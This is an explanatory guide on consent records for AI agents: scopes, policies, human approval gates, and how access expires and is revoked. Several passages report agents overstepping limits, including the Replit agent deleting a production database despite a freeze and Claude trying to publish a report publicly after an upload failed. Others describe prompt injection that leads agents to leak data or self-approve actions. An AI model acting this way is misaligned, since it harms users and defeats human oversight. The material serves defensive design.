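The two results are compatible because the attacks were different. Hagverdiyev counted an action as harmful only if it fell outside the permitted actions and resources, and the limited token blocks such actions. Sharma and colleagues included attacks that stay within a permitted action and change its details. Hagverdiyev also wrote a separate permission for each task, which is much narrower than `tickets:read` for 90 days. The support assistant's scopes would stop it from deleting a ticket, but not from putting one customer's address in a draft to another customer.

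Another option is a policy, a rule that software checks on each call, such as "no email to outside addresses without a manager's approval". *Overlaying Governance* proposes basing each decision on the current state of all delegations, with conditions such as region, so that changes take effect before a token expires. Sharma and colleagues regard policies as a separate layer, so a $500 payment limit doesn't entitle an agent to pay $499 when the user said $100.

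| | Scopes | Policies | Task-scoped credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they limit | Kinds of operation | Whatever a rule can express | The exact calls one task needs |
| Who sets the limit | The service defines it and the owner grants it | Usually an administrator | Software derives it from the user's task |
| Main weakness | They ignore amounts, recipients and purpose | Good rules take expertise to write | They need a precise task and a correct translation |

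Task-scoped credentials suit one-off tasks better than ongoing work. PAuth relies on the user reviewing a specific, unambiguous task, but the support assistant must answer whatever arrives. The company could treat each ticket as a task, but the customer who writes it may be an attacker. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* raises a related objection, that a manipulated prompt may lead the software to derive more access than anyone intended.

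A company connecting an agent through MCP in 2026 will mostly have to work with scopes, because the protocol uses them, but it can add its own policies. For the support assistant, the most useful policy would allow personal details in a draft only if they come from the ticket it answers. The record should list that policy beside `replies:draft` and name the system that checks it.

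## Where a person must approve

Even a well-chosen scope can allow an action that somebody should check every time. A consent record specifies human gates for such actions, where the agent stops until a person approves. The support assistant has one gate, before it sends a reply.

### Three decisions that people confuse

| Decision | Who makes it | When | What it settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving the integration | Someone with authority over the ticket system | Before the assistant gets a token | Whether the assistant may connect, and on what terms |
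| Consenting as the resource owner | The employee who signs in for the company | 1 September, on the consent screen | Whether the authorization server may issue tokens |
| Confirming an action | A support employee | Whenever a reply is ready | Whether this text goes to this customer |

The consent record states the decision to approve the integration and sets the rules for confirming actions.

WorkOS's *Step-up authentication for AI agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that tries to delete a production environment three hours after its user signed in. The sign-in does not count as approval of the deletion. Approving individual actions also does not settle whether the agent should keep its access. A support employee who approves forty replies in October hasn't decided whether the assistant should stay connected in December.

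Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends that a person always be able to refuse an agent's call, and that the client show a tool's inputs before sending them. Neither is a requirement, so an approver can't assume the client will ask anyone for permission before a call.

### The fields of a gate

| Field | Entry for sending a reply |
|---|---|
| Class of action | Any message from the ticket system to a customer |
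| Who may approve | A support employee on shift who can open the ticket |
| What they see | Recipient, full text, attachments and the customer's last message, all displayed by the ticket system |
| How long the request waits | Eight working hours |
| If nobody answers | The reply stays unsent and the ticket returns to the normal queue |
| Who may not approve | The assistant, any other agent, and whoever asked for the reply |
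| Enforced by | The ticket server, because the assistant doesn't have `replies:send` |

The class should describe an effect instead of naming a tool. If the gate covered only `send_reply`, it would miss a `send_bulk_reply` tool that the ticket service adds later.

Silence must never count as approval, a rule that also appears in UT Austin's lecture *Authorization you build*. Otherwise, an attacker could get approval by triggering the request at three in the morning, when the approver is probably asleep. The July 2026 revision of MCP makes long waits easier to handle. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, a server can respond that it needs input and end the exchange, and the client repeats the call once the person has answered.

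Enforcing the ban on self-approval is partly a technical problem, because an agent that controls a browser may be able to open an approval link and click the button. WorkOS therefore puts the approval on a page outside the agent's channel and makes approvers prove their identity again if they haven't done so recently. MCP can also display a confirmation form inside the chat, but the answer comes back through the same client that made the request.

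When an assistant replies to a ticket, the requester is usually the customer, who might write "your manager has already approved this" in the ticket. The requester can also be an employee who told the assistant what to write. Someone who works alone has to be both requester and approver, and WorkOS's design has users approve their own agents' requests. Self-approval catches the agent's mistakes but doesn't stop a dishonest user.

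A system must also enforce the approval gate. In July 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a live database with records on about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies, although its user had repeatedly ordered a freeze on changes. As UT Austin points out, the freeze was only an instruction, which the model could ignore, and the agent's credentials worked on the production system. The support assistant can't ignore its gate this way.

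Existing products tend to cover only some of these fields. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares approval prompts on six points: what needs approval, how finely, what triggers the prompt, which answers it offers, how it limits fatigue, and how much information it shows. The list omits who may approve and what happens if nobody does, perhaps because most of these products have one user at the keyboard. Some products let the user edit an action as well as accept or reject it. Editing would suit replies, provided the ticket system sends the edited text.

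### Tying an approval to the exact arguments

Suppose an agent asks to post a comment on a code change, and a person reads the comment and approves it. The proxy that routes the agent's calls then lets the agent post any comment in that repository for the next hour. *Approval-Aware MCP Proxies for Remote Tool Routing* (2026), a blog post, describes this failure. The agent can retry with different text or in a different place without anyone seeing the new version first.

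The post proposes a signed permission that names one tool and one code change, expires after five minutes and works only once. The sample code doesn't check the comment's text, so an altered comment would still get through. The post separately recommends adding a hash of a short summary, but a hash of the full text would be safer.

An agent, or an attacker who controls it, could also exploit a loose approval on purpose. It could request approval for something harmless, wait for the click, and use the approval for a different call. WorkOS's server accepts an approval only if all of these hold:

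- The same user approved it.
- The agent is calling the same tool.
- A hash of the arguments matches the one stored with the request.
- Nobody has used the approval before.
- It is less than five minutes since the agent made the request.

The server checks these conditions and marks the approval as used in a single step, so two simultaneous calls can't both succeed. Developers who copy the tutorial's hash function should change it. It works for the tutorial's single argument, but JavaScript would drop most nested fields before computing the hash. If a message's recipient and text were in a nested object, both could change without changing the hash.

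Strict matching causes false rejections because models don't always repeat a call in the same form. *DelegationBench* (2026) tests when models ask before acting, and its strict rule rejected 477 of 1,133 calls to the expected tool. An automated classification attributed 357 of the rejections to differences in form alone, 59 to changed values and 17 to a changed target. A human audit found errors in this classification but confirmed that differences in form caused many false rejections.

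Software can put both calls into a standard form before comparing them. It is simpler for the server to store the approved call and run that copy, so the agent never has to repeat it. In the example, the employee would approve version 3 of a draft. The ticket server would then send version 3 even if the assistant saved version 4 while the employee was reading.

Circumstances can also change after the approval. In an example from *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026), someone approves payment of an invoice and the company then blocks the vendor, which should invalidate the approval. Approval of a reply may also no longer hold if the customer writes again before it is sent. The ticket server should check for new messages just before sending and, if it finds any, ask the employee to review the reply again.

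### What the approver needs to see

An approval request can show a tool call's exact arguments without showing the reason to refuse it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. An instruction planted in a vendor's note leads the agent to put the full invoice data in a file called `report.csv`. The agent then requests approval to send the auditor that file. The tool, recipient and file name all look right, and only the earlier steps show that the file contains the full invoice data.

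The researchers tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, 20 for each screen. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Also the exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
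| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The study was exploratory, and the difference between the last two screens could be chance. The overall pattern still suggests that a gate should show more than the pending call. For the support assistant, a useful line would be "This draft contains an address from ticket 5107, which belongs to another customer." To show this, the ticket system would need software that traces where the text came from. Hossain and colleagues' tracing software detected 89.2% of violations in a separate test, so a missing warning doesn't prove that a call is safe.

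The labels on the approval screen must come from the system that carries out the action. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tests a trick in which an argument has a trustworthy name, such as "Target", but the real target is something else.

### Proving that someone approved

The ticket system's log can show who sent a reply. Such proof is harder to get when an agent acts on an outside service. Suppose the company also runs a refund agent, with its own client ID, and the team lead must approve each refund before a payment company issues it.

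The draft by Liu and colleagues would let the authorization server put a record of that approval in the token:

```json
{
  "id": "urn:uuid:f81d4fae-7dec-11d0-a765-00a0c91e6bf6",
  "user_confirmation": {
    "displayed_content": "Refund 40 euros for order 7730",
    "user_action": "button_click",
    "timestamp": 1791280800
  },
  "as_signature": "eyJhbGciOiJFUzI1NiJ9..MEUCIQDx..."
}
```

The server records the text it displayed, what the team lead did, and when. It then signs these details together with the record's ID. The payment company can verify the signature with the server's public key and check that the token was not issued before the approval.

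The signature proves that the server recorded a confirmation, but not that the team lead gave one, because the server controls both the screen and the signing key, and a compromised server could create a false record. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding a signature from the user's side or an independent audit where the proof has to be stronger.

The displayed text may also be too loose. The draft's example, "Add items under $50 to cart", would cover many different carts. To tie the approval to one refund, the text must include the amount and the order, and the payment company must compare both with the request. The draft also accepts `implicit_consent` as a user action, which a gate should treat as no approval. An agent that gets tokens with its own credentials can't produce this evidence, because no user takes part. The draft expires on 25 December 2026 unless someone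 renews it.

### Approval on a separate device

The team lead may be away from the computer, or there may be no browser session at all. Fernandez, Walter and colleagues (2021), in *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow*, define a standard for this, known as CIBA. With the refund agent, it would work like this:

1. The agent's program sends the authorization server a request that identifies the team lead and lists the scopes it needs.
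2. The server returns a request ID and its lifetime, which is 120 seconds in the standard's example. The program can ask for a different lifetime.
3. The server contacts the team lead's phone. The team lead signs in there and approves or refuses.
4. The program asks the server for the result at intervals, by default at least five seconds apart. If the team lead has approved, it receives a token and the request ID stops working.

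Asking for approval on a separate device makes it harder for the agent to approve in the person's place. CIBA's other protections suit agents less well, because it was designed with bank tellers and call centres in mind. A request can carry a short message, such as a code, that appears on both devices so that the user can match them. When an agent works in the background, the user has no second screen to check the code against. The client also supplies this message, so a compromised agent could describe a large refund as a small one.

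CIBA can require a secret code from the user before the server sends an approval prompt, which stops strangers from flooding the user's phone with requests. The client must ask for the code each time and may not store it, so an unattended agent can't use this protection.

When a person approves a refund, the agent gets a token. If the token has a broad refund scope, the agent could use it to pay other refunds until it expires. *PACT* (Valverde, 2026), a draft proposal for agents, adds a structured description of the action to the request and limits how often the agent may use the permission. It also sets a minimum approval strength for each kind of action: none, an active session, or a biometric check such as a fingerprint. The April version had an expiry date of 20 October 2026.

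### How often people say yes

The best-known figures on approval prompts come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which used to ask by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. The earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. By June 2026, 62% of users had either switched the prompts off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

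The 97% approval rate doesn't show that people approve carelessly, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, which suggests that they read some requests, but they may reject a plan because they dislike the approach rather than because it is dangerous.

Measuring vigilance requires planting a harmful request. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

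| Study | Reviewers | Unwanted requests | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, consequence stated | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 people from outside the software industry | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. The requests the study counted as unwanted were to do things beyond the task, such as read private messages or buy an airport lounge pass, but some people may have been happy to allow them.

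The studies differ too much to compare directly, but the frequency of bad requests probably explains part of the gap. People who see a problem in every second request keep looking for the next one. A company's real approvers will see harmful requests much less often, so Anthropic's result is probably closer to their experience. But its testers had less to lose than real approvers because the code wasn't theirs. Anthropic also published the figures to support its decision to replace most prompts with an automated check.

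### Few gates or many

The argument for few approval gates is that each extra prompt uses up the user's attention. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives some evidence from incidents. It found that user review contributed to the trouble in 105 of 290 reports about agents and files. In 80 of those 105, the user had let actions through automatically, and 31 involved prompts that told the user too little. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains.

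The argument for requiring approval at many points is that nobody can list every dangerous action beforehand. At Anthropic, after a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. An approver who had allowed uploads to the internal drive might never have thought to forbid publishing the report elsewhere.

Yan's experiment also supports frequent approval. People who approved every action blocked 59.6% of the unwanted ones, compared with about 40% for people who first wrote their own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. The rules cut prompts from 18 to about 11 but didn't reliably save time. But the study covered only 18 actions in about 11 minutes, so it can't show what happens after hundreds of prompts.

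The rule-writers chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions that came up. Consent records are also rules that people write in advance, so they could have the same problem. Requiring approval postpones the decision, and the person who makes it later may have less time and information. If the job doesn't need an action, the record should forbid it.

Automated checks can take over some of the routine work. Anthropic's check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. In an earlier test on 52 real cases where Claude had overstepped, it missed 17%. In those misses, it usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed, sometimes because they had approved something similar before. Treating approval of one comment as permission for an hour of comments is the same error. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes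 changes to production systems.

The evidence supports using few gates with informative screens, backed by software that handles routine checks. Reviewing the support assistant's drafts carefully will be hard, because an employee may see two hundred a day. The policy that keeps other customers' details out of drafts should run before an employee sees the drafts. To check whether employees are still reading, the company could also copy Anthropic's method and occasionally plant a draft with an obvious error, set up so that it can't reach a customer.

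### A test for choosing gates

Three questions help to decide which actions need a gate:

1. Is the action impossible to undo completely?
2. Does it affect anyone besides the person who asked for it?
3. Could untrusted text have influenced the request?

A workable rule is to require a person's approval when at least two answers are yes. Software can't reliably tell whether a customer's message changed the model's choice, so the third answer should be yes whenever the agent has read outside text during the task.

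| Action | Impossible to undo? | Affects others? | Untrusted text? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save a draft reply | No | No | Yes | No gate |
| Pause an order after a scheduled stock check | No | Yes | No | No gate |
| Pause an order because of a ticket | No | Yes | Yes | One approver |
| Send a reply | Yes | Yes | Yes | One approver |
| Delete all closed tickets | Yes | Yes | Yes | Forbid, or require two approvers |

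Deleting a draft would be easy to undo if the ticket system kept old versions and impossible if it didn't, so the approver has to check how the system works. The approver should also consider whether someone would notice the mistake in time. Resuming a paused order the same day can fix the problem, but it does much less good if the order was for a birthday that has already passed.

The record also needs a default for actions nobody foresaw. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a pattern that applies prohibitions first, then permissions, and refers any action covered by neither to a person. If the ticket service added a tool for merging customer accounts in October, the assistant would have to ask before using it, even though no one had written an approval rule for it in September.

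## Expiry and revocation

An agent's access ends when it expires at a time set in advance or when somebody revokes it early. The consent record needs an entry for each, because an agent that renews its own tokens won't stop by itself on the agreed day. Requiring human approval for an action can delay that action, but it doesn't end the agent's access.

### Four end dates

Four things can end in the support assistant's connection, and they need not end together.

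| What ends | When, in the example | Who sets the date | What happens then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access token | 60 minutes after issue | Authorization server | The assistant gets another |
| Refresh token or grant | Unknown until someone asks the operator | Authorization server | The assistant needs a new sign-in |
| Approval | 30 November 2026 | The company | Nothing, unless a system enforces the date |
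| Task | When staff stop using the drafts | Nobody | Nothing, unless somebody notices |

A refresh token and its grant can also end at different times. Some authorization servers replace the refresh token each time the client uses it. If every replacement starts a new lifetime, the grant can last for years even though no single refresh token does.

Each access token expires after 60 minutes, which makes the connection look more temporary than it is. The click on 1 September lets the assistant keep getting new tokens, about 2,160 of them by the end date of 30 November. That date is in a company record that the authorization server can't read, so the server handles a refresh request that day like any other. The assistant therefore keeps its access into December unless someone has linked the grant to the record.

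The most reliable way to make the grant expire with the consent is to set a maximum lifetime of 90 days on the grant when the employee consents. If the authorization server has no such setting, the company can schedule a script to delete the grant on the expiry date. A calendar reminder for the accountable owner is the weakest option. If the consent expires at the end of 30 November and the assistant refreshes its access token at 23:40 that day, a normal one-hour token would work until 00:40 on 1 December, so the authorization server should limit that token's lifetime to 20 minutes.

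The task can also end before the approval expires. Suppose the support team switches to another product on 23 October and stops opening the drafts. The approval would still have 38 days left, so the agent could get another 912 access tokens for a job that no longer exists. A date check wouldn't catch this, because every token would fall within the approved period.

### A date, a period of inactivity or an event

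Software can enforce a fixed expiry date without any information about the work, but this also means the date may have little to do with when the work ends.

An inactivity limit can end connections that everyone has forgotten. The OAuth 2.1 draft recommends that refresh tokens expire after some time without use and leaves the length to the authorization server. But an agent can stay active when nobody needs it. The support assistant may refresh its token every hour after staff have stopped reading its drafts, and a thief who uses a stolen refresh token keeps it from expiring. Measuring what people do with the agent's output works better. For instance, the approval could end after 14 days in which nobody sends a draft. An agent that prepares quarterly accounts would need a much longer limit, or it would lose access between jobs.

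Consent follows its purpose most closely when it expires at a specified event. US health privacy law has allowed this since the early 2000s under 45 CFR 164.508, which covers the signed form a patient uses to let a hospital or insurer disclose their health information. According to the current text on eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations, the form must contain either an expiration date or an expiration event that relates to the patient or the purpose. A form that leaves this blank is not valid. The health department, HHS, gives as examples one year after signature, the day a minor comes of age, and the end of enrolment in a health plan. Separate HHS guidance suggests that permission to send messages about a prescribed drug could end when the prescription does. Research is an exception, and a form for that purpose may list the expiration as "none".

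The rule treats dates and events differently in one respect. A form lapses as soon as its date has passed, but an event ends it only once the organization knows that the event has occurred. An entry such as "until the backlog is cleared" therefore needs a named person to report the event, and a date in case nobody does. HHS adds that a stricter state law overrides a longer date on the form. The company can apply the same principle and let the earliest limit win:

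```
Approval ends at the earliest of:
  30 November 2026, end of day
  14 days in which nobody sends a drafted reply
  the support team stops using the assistant
    (reported by the head of customer support)
```

### The 90-day rule in UK open banking

UK open banking has used a fixed renewal period for a large number of working connections. A budgeting app may fetch a customer's account data in the background, normally up to four times a day. Under *Article 36 Data exchanges*, from the UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the customer must have confirmed to the app within the previous 90 days that they still consent.

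Until 2022, customers of open banking services had to use two security credentials to prove their identity to their bank again every 90 days. The FCA's *Changes to the SCA-RTS* (2021) found that this drove people away. It cites a trade association, which reported that 35% to 87% of customers stopped using the services as a result. Finextra's *FCA boosts open banking by removing 3 month re-authentication requirement* gives a lower range, 20% to 40%, also from a trade association. The industry stood to gain from a looser rule, and some of those customers may have left because they no longer wanted the service.

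The FCA now has the app, rather than the bank, ask customers every 90 days whether they still consent. The FCA's *Article 10A Payment account information accessed through an account information service provider* lets a bank skip the repeated identity check once the customer has passed it through the same app. This exemption covers only balances and the last 90 days of transactions. The change took effect on 26 March 2022, and the FCA's *Strong Customer Authentication* encourages banks to use the exemption but doesn't require it.

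Reconfirmation shows only that somebody still wants the service, so checking that the right person is renewing takes a repeated identity check. Reconfirmation alone is reasonable for an unchanged, low-risk connection, but renewal for an agent that can move money should require the identity check as well.

Who asks for consent also matters. A budgeting app benefits when its customer says yes, and the support assistant's vendor would too, so the company's own system should ask the accountable owner, with the vendor's figures as one input.

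The choice of 90 days is arbitrary. Vixio's *AISPs Win As FCA Changes SCA Rules* reported that the European Banking Authority was considering 180 days for its own version of the check. The UK rules may change again. *Modernising payment services regulation*, a Treasury consultation that closed on 6 October 2026, asked whether the rules on authentication and consent need updating for payments that agents make. According to A&O Shearman's *UK modernising payment services regulation*, the government has committed to revoking the current authentication provisions so that the FCA can write rules based on outcomes.

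### Interrupted work and routine renewals

The open banking figures support the common complaint that expiry breaks working systems. The support assistant's expiry date, 30 November 2026, is awkward because it is the Monday after Black Friday, when an online shop can expect many delivery questions.

The owner can avoid much of the damage by starting the renewal on 9 November, or the approver can avoid it by choosing an end date in a quiet week. The record should also state what happens if the approval lapses. If the support assistant's approval lapses, staff go back to writing replies themselves, which is slower but loses nothing. If the agent restarts failed servers at night, a lapse could cause an outage, so somebody has to be on call when its approval ends.

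An automatic grace period is a poor solution because the end of the grace period soon becomes the real end date. If the approver needs more time, they can enter a new date and a reason. The program that hosts the agent should treat a refused token refresh as the end of the job, because an agent that searched for another credential to finish the job would defeat the purpose of the end date.

The opposite complaint is that people will renew every connection without checking it, which the evidence on approval prompts makes likely. A company with 200 connections on 90-day terms would face about 810 renewals a year, or three every working day. Finextra's *FCA's amendment to the 90 day PSD2 rule comes into effect* describes the open banking version of renewal as a simple choice of "yes" or "no", which is easy to answer by habit.

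Longer terms for harmless connections reduce the number. A yearly renewal is probably enough for an agent that reads public data. For the rest, the renewal page should show facts that didn't exist in September:

- which scopes the assistant used, and which it never touched;
- how many drafts staff sent, rewrote or deleted;
- which requests for extra scopes the company refused;
- whether the accountable owner still has the job.

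The page should also offer renewal with fewer permissions, and it shouldn't fill in last time's reasons automatically.

Requiring renewal is useful even if people approve requests carelessly, because it can end access that no longer has an owner. If the head of customer support leaves and no one takes over the assistant, the renewal request goes unanswered and the access ends. This works only if access expires by default. A system that renews unless someone objects would keep the assistant running without an owner.

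### What revocation stops

Revocation means withdrawing access before its end date. Unlike expiry, it requires someone to make a decision on the day, and that person may be in a hurry and may not have set up the connection. Several other actions feel like revocation but don't fully withdraw access.

| Action | What it stops | What can keep working |
|---|---|---|
| Revoking one access token | That token, at servers that learn of the revocation | The refresh token, which gets another |
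| Revoking the grant | New tokens | Access tokens already issued, and jobs already queued |
| Changing the employee's password | Sign-ins with the old password | Often the grant, because the assistant never had the password |
| Removing the app | The program on the user's screen | The grant, and tokens on the vendor's servers |
| Stopping the agent's process | That one program | Jobs and credentials it has passed to others |

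With OAuth, changing a password no longer reliably shuts out a program. An authorization server may revoke refresh tokens when a password changes, but OAuth doesn't require it to, so an employee who changes their password because they are suspicious of the assistant may not cut off its access.

Revoking a token has the same two limits as revoking a patient's authorization under US health privacy law. A patient can revoke an authorization in writing at any time, but the revocation doesn't affect anything the organization has already done in reliance on the authorization. The revocation also takes effect only when the organization knows about it. In the example, revoking the grant doesn't recall a reply that a customer has already received, and the ticket server will keep accepting the current token until the token expires or the server receives notice of the revocation.

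### The revocation fields

| Field | Entry for the support assistant |
|---|---|
| Who may revoke | The head of customer support, anyone on the security team, and the employee who consented |
| Where | The "Connected apps" page at `https://login.tickets.example` |
| What to revoke | The grant for `https://assistant.example/client.json` at `/support`, with its refresh tokens and any live access tokens |
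| Longest delay | 60 minutes |
| How to check | No grant on the page, and no successful calls from the client ID after the delay |
| Queued work | The support lead cancels scheduled jobs and reviews unsent drafts |
| Copied data | The vendor deletes ticket text and drafts within 30 days and confirms in writing |

More people should be able to revoke access than to approve it, because a mistaken revocation is usually easy to reverse. A phone call to the security team at night should be enough to revoke access, and somebody can write it down in the morning. The company shouldn't copy the US rule that a revocation must be in writing.

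The entry on what to revoke has to identify the specific grant. Several employees may have connected the same client, each with a separate grant, and revoking one leaves the others active. If the vendor is breached, the company may need to revoke all of them at once, as users of the Drift chat agent had to in August 2025.

The vendor holds the tokens, so the company can't check that revocation worked by trying them. It can, however, rehearse revocation before the assistant goes live. Someone connects a test client to the ticket server, revokes the client's grant, and repeats a harmless call every minute until the server returns a 401. If the measured time exceeds the promised figure, it goes in the record as the longest delay.

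Revoking access doesn't retrieve data that has already left the server. The US rule requires the form to warn patients that a recipient may pass their information on, and that the rule may then no longer protect it. An agent can hold copies in its logs, memory and search index, and Zhou and Zhang note that a cached result can outlast access to its source. The support assistant could still use September's tickets to answer questions without contacting the ticket server. The company has to rely largely on the vendor's assurance that it has deleted the copies, so the deletion terms belong in the contract as well as in the record.

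### The delay after revocation

Many access tokens are self-contained, so the server can check one without contacting another service. The ticket server verifies the signature, audience, scopes and expiry time from the token itself, and revoking the grant doesn't change any of them.

| Time | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The authorization server issues a token | It is valid until 11:00 |
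| 10:05 | The owner revokes the grant | The next refresh will fail |
| 10:06 | The assistant asks for a ticket | The ticket server returns it |
| 10:59 | The assistant asks for another | The ticket server returns it |
| 11:00 | The token expires | The ticket server returns a 401, and the authorization server refuses a new token |

The assistant keeps its access for 55 minutes after the owner thinks it has gone. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, suggest budgeting for this delay by counting the operations that can still get through:

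```
late calls = calls per minute × (token lifetime + delivery delay)
```

The delivery delay is the time between the owner's decision to revoke access and the authorization server learning of it. If this delay is 2 minutes, the assistant makes 10 calls a minute, and an access token issued just before the server learns of the revocation lasts 60 minutes, up to 620 calls can succeed after the owner's decision.

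There are three common ways to reduce the number.

Shortening the token lifetime requires no new software. With 5-minute tokens, the limit falls to 70 calls, but the assistant needs 25,920 tokens over 90 days instead of 2,160, and it stops working within minutes if the authorization server goes down.

With **status checks**, the ticket server doesn't rely on the token's own contents. It sends the token to the authorization server, which replies whether the token is still active. OAuth calls this token introspection, and the reply for a revoked token can be as short as `{"active": false}`. Checking on every call brings the delay between revoking a token and rejecting it close to zero, but it adds a network request each time and makes the ticket server dependent on the authorization server. Many servers therefore cache the reply. If the ticket server caches it for 30 seconds, a revoked token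 can work for up to another 30 seconds.

With **shared revocation signals**, the authorization server notifies the ticket server when someone revokes a grant, and the ticket server then rejects the affected tokens. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework standardizes these messages. They can arrive within seconds and add no overhead to ordinary calls. But both servers have to support them, and if a message is lost, the token keeps working until it expires.

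| Method | Longest delay | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| 60-minute tokens alone | 60 minutes | None |
| 5-minute tokens | 5 minutes | Twelve times as many refreshes |
| Status check on every call | Almost none | An extra request per call |
| Shared signals | Usually seconds, otherwise the token's lifetime | Support on both sides |

These methods can be combined. The ticket server could accept 10-minute tokens for reading and check a token's status only before it exports data or changes something. For the refund agent, a status check before each refund is worth the extra request, given the money at stake. In an emergency, the ticket service may also be able to block the client ID on its own server, so the record should include the operator's emergency contact.

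### Jobs that outlive the token

An agent that works for hours may leave work with other systems by queuing jobs, scheduling a task for the evening or asking another agent for help. A job that the ticket server accepted at 09:50 might run at 14:00 without a token, because the server checked the permission when the job arrived.

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a case in which an agent's actions can still take effect after the agent appears to have been stopped. The agent puts a message in a queue and makes a reservation with an outside service. Its operator then cancels the task and gets a confirmation, revokes the token, and sees the process exit. But the message is already in the queue, and a remote worker can still turn the reservation into a purchase.

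Cancelling an agent's task often doesn't guarantee that it will stop. *Airlock* (2026) reports that the A2A protocol, which agents use to work with each other, attempts to cancel a task but may not succeed, and that the agent framework CrewAI has time limits but no stop command. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) found that whether cancelling stops an action already under way can depend on the programming language.

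Zhu and Wang define a stricter goal, which they call root-scoped quiescence. A root is an original authorization, such as the employee's click on 1 September. Quiescence means that no new action can depend on the revoked root, and that somebody has accounted for every action a service accepted under it before the stop. Their protocol works in four steps:

1. A central ledger retires the root, so nobody can issue new permissions under it. The researchers call this the cut.
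2. Each service that can carry out an action installs a fence, a check that rejects anything still relying on the retired root.
3. Each service reports on the tasks, credentials, messages and reservations that depended on the root. Each one must have ended, gone through before the fence, or moved to another valid authorization.
4. A coordinator matches every message that one service sent with the receipt at the other end. Two services can both look idle while a message is on its way between them.

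The result is "quiescent", "not quiescent" or "indeterminate". A service that can't report on its jobs leads to "indeterminate", however long the operator waits.

To test the design, Zhu and Wang ran 17 cases with a real worker process and a local ledger. The worker had scheduled an action before anyone tried to stop it. The action still went through in both cases with cancellation alone and in the one case with a cut but no fence. The service rejected it in both cases with a cut and a fence. It also rejected late actions after a restart and from a process working with outdated information. All 17 cases ended as the researchers had specified. A separately written checker produced the same result in every case and rejected all 44 falsified histories.

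The tests contacted no outside service and used harmless ledger entries as the actions, so they support the logic of the design but can't show whether real providers would install fences or report honestly. Zhu and Wang treat a service as unprovable if it offers no way to check. Many services in use today probably fall into that category.

A company can still use the main idea. The ticket server should check the grant again when a queued job runs, as well as when it accepts the job. If it can't, the person who revokes access has to find the assistant's jobs and cancel them. The record can use the three results for its completion check, so that if nobody could inspect the queued work, the revocation stays open as "unknown" instead of closing as "done".

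### Revoking one delegation among several

Deciding who should lose access is harder when agents share another agent. Suppose the support assistant and a billing assistant both use the same translation agent, and the company withdraws the support assistant's permission to use it. Cutting off the translation agent would also interrupt the billing assistant, which still has a valid reason to use it.

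Liu and colleagues built VERA to decide such cases. It represents the permissions as a graph, in which each edge is one agent's delegation to another. An agent keeps its authority as long as at least one unbroken path leads back to an owner. If `G` is the graph and `e` is the withdrawn delegation, the agents that should lose authority are:

```
reach(G) minus reach(G without e)
```

The first term is every agent that a path reached before the withdrawal, and the second is every agent that a path still reaches afterwards. Two simpler methods get this wrong in different ways:

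| Delegation withdrawn | Who should lose authority | Cutting everything downstream | Cutting only within the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support assistant to the shared translation agent | Nobody | Cuts the translation agent by mistake | Cuts the translation agent by mistake |
| Support assistant to an archive agent, which uses another company's search agent | Both the archive agent and the search agent | Correct | Misses the search agent |

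Software that checks withdrawals one at a time can also fail to cut off an agent when a company withdraws several delegations together. If the company withdraws both assistants' permission to use the translation agent, each check finds a valid path through the other assistant, so the translation agent keeps its access even though no path remains. In about 21% of 39,991 randomly generated sets of withdrawals, combining the results of separate checks missed at least one agent that should have been cut off. This matters most during an incident, when people tend to revoke many things at once.

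Liu and colleagues tested VERA on workflows in LangGraph, a framework for building agents. They ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each, producing 2,000 signed delegation decisions. In 13 of the 25 combinations, some agent had more than one source of authority. When one source was withdrawn and another remained, VERA kept the shared agent running in all 320 cases, while revoking all downstream authority stopped it every time. Revoking authority only within one company was correct in 49% of 1,960 withdrawals, and it revoked too little in all 880 that should have affected another company's agents.

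VERA's perfect score is less impressive than it sounds, because its rule also defines the right answer. The useful findings are the failure rates of the simpler methods and the fact that other companies can verify the result from signed records. The workflows were controlled, so the percentages don't show how common shared agents are in practice. The rule also assumes any one authorization is enough. If company policy required both the support and billing teams to approve the translation agent, losing either approval should stop the agent.

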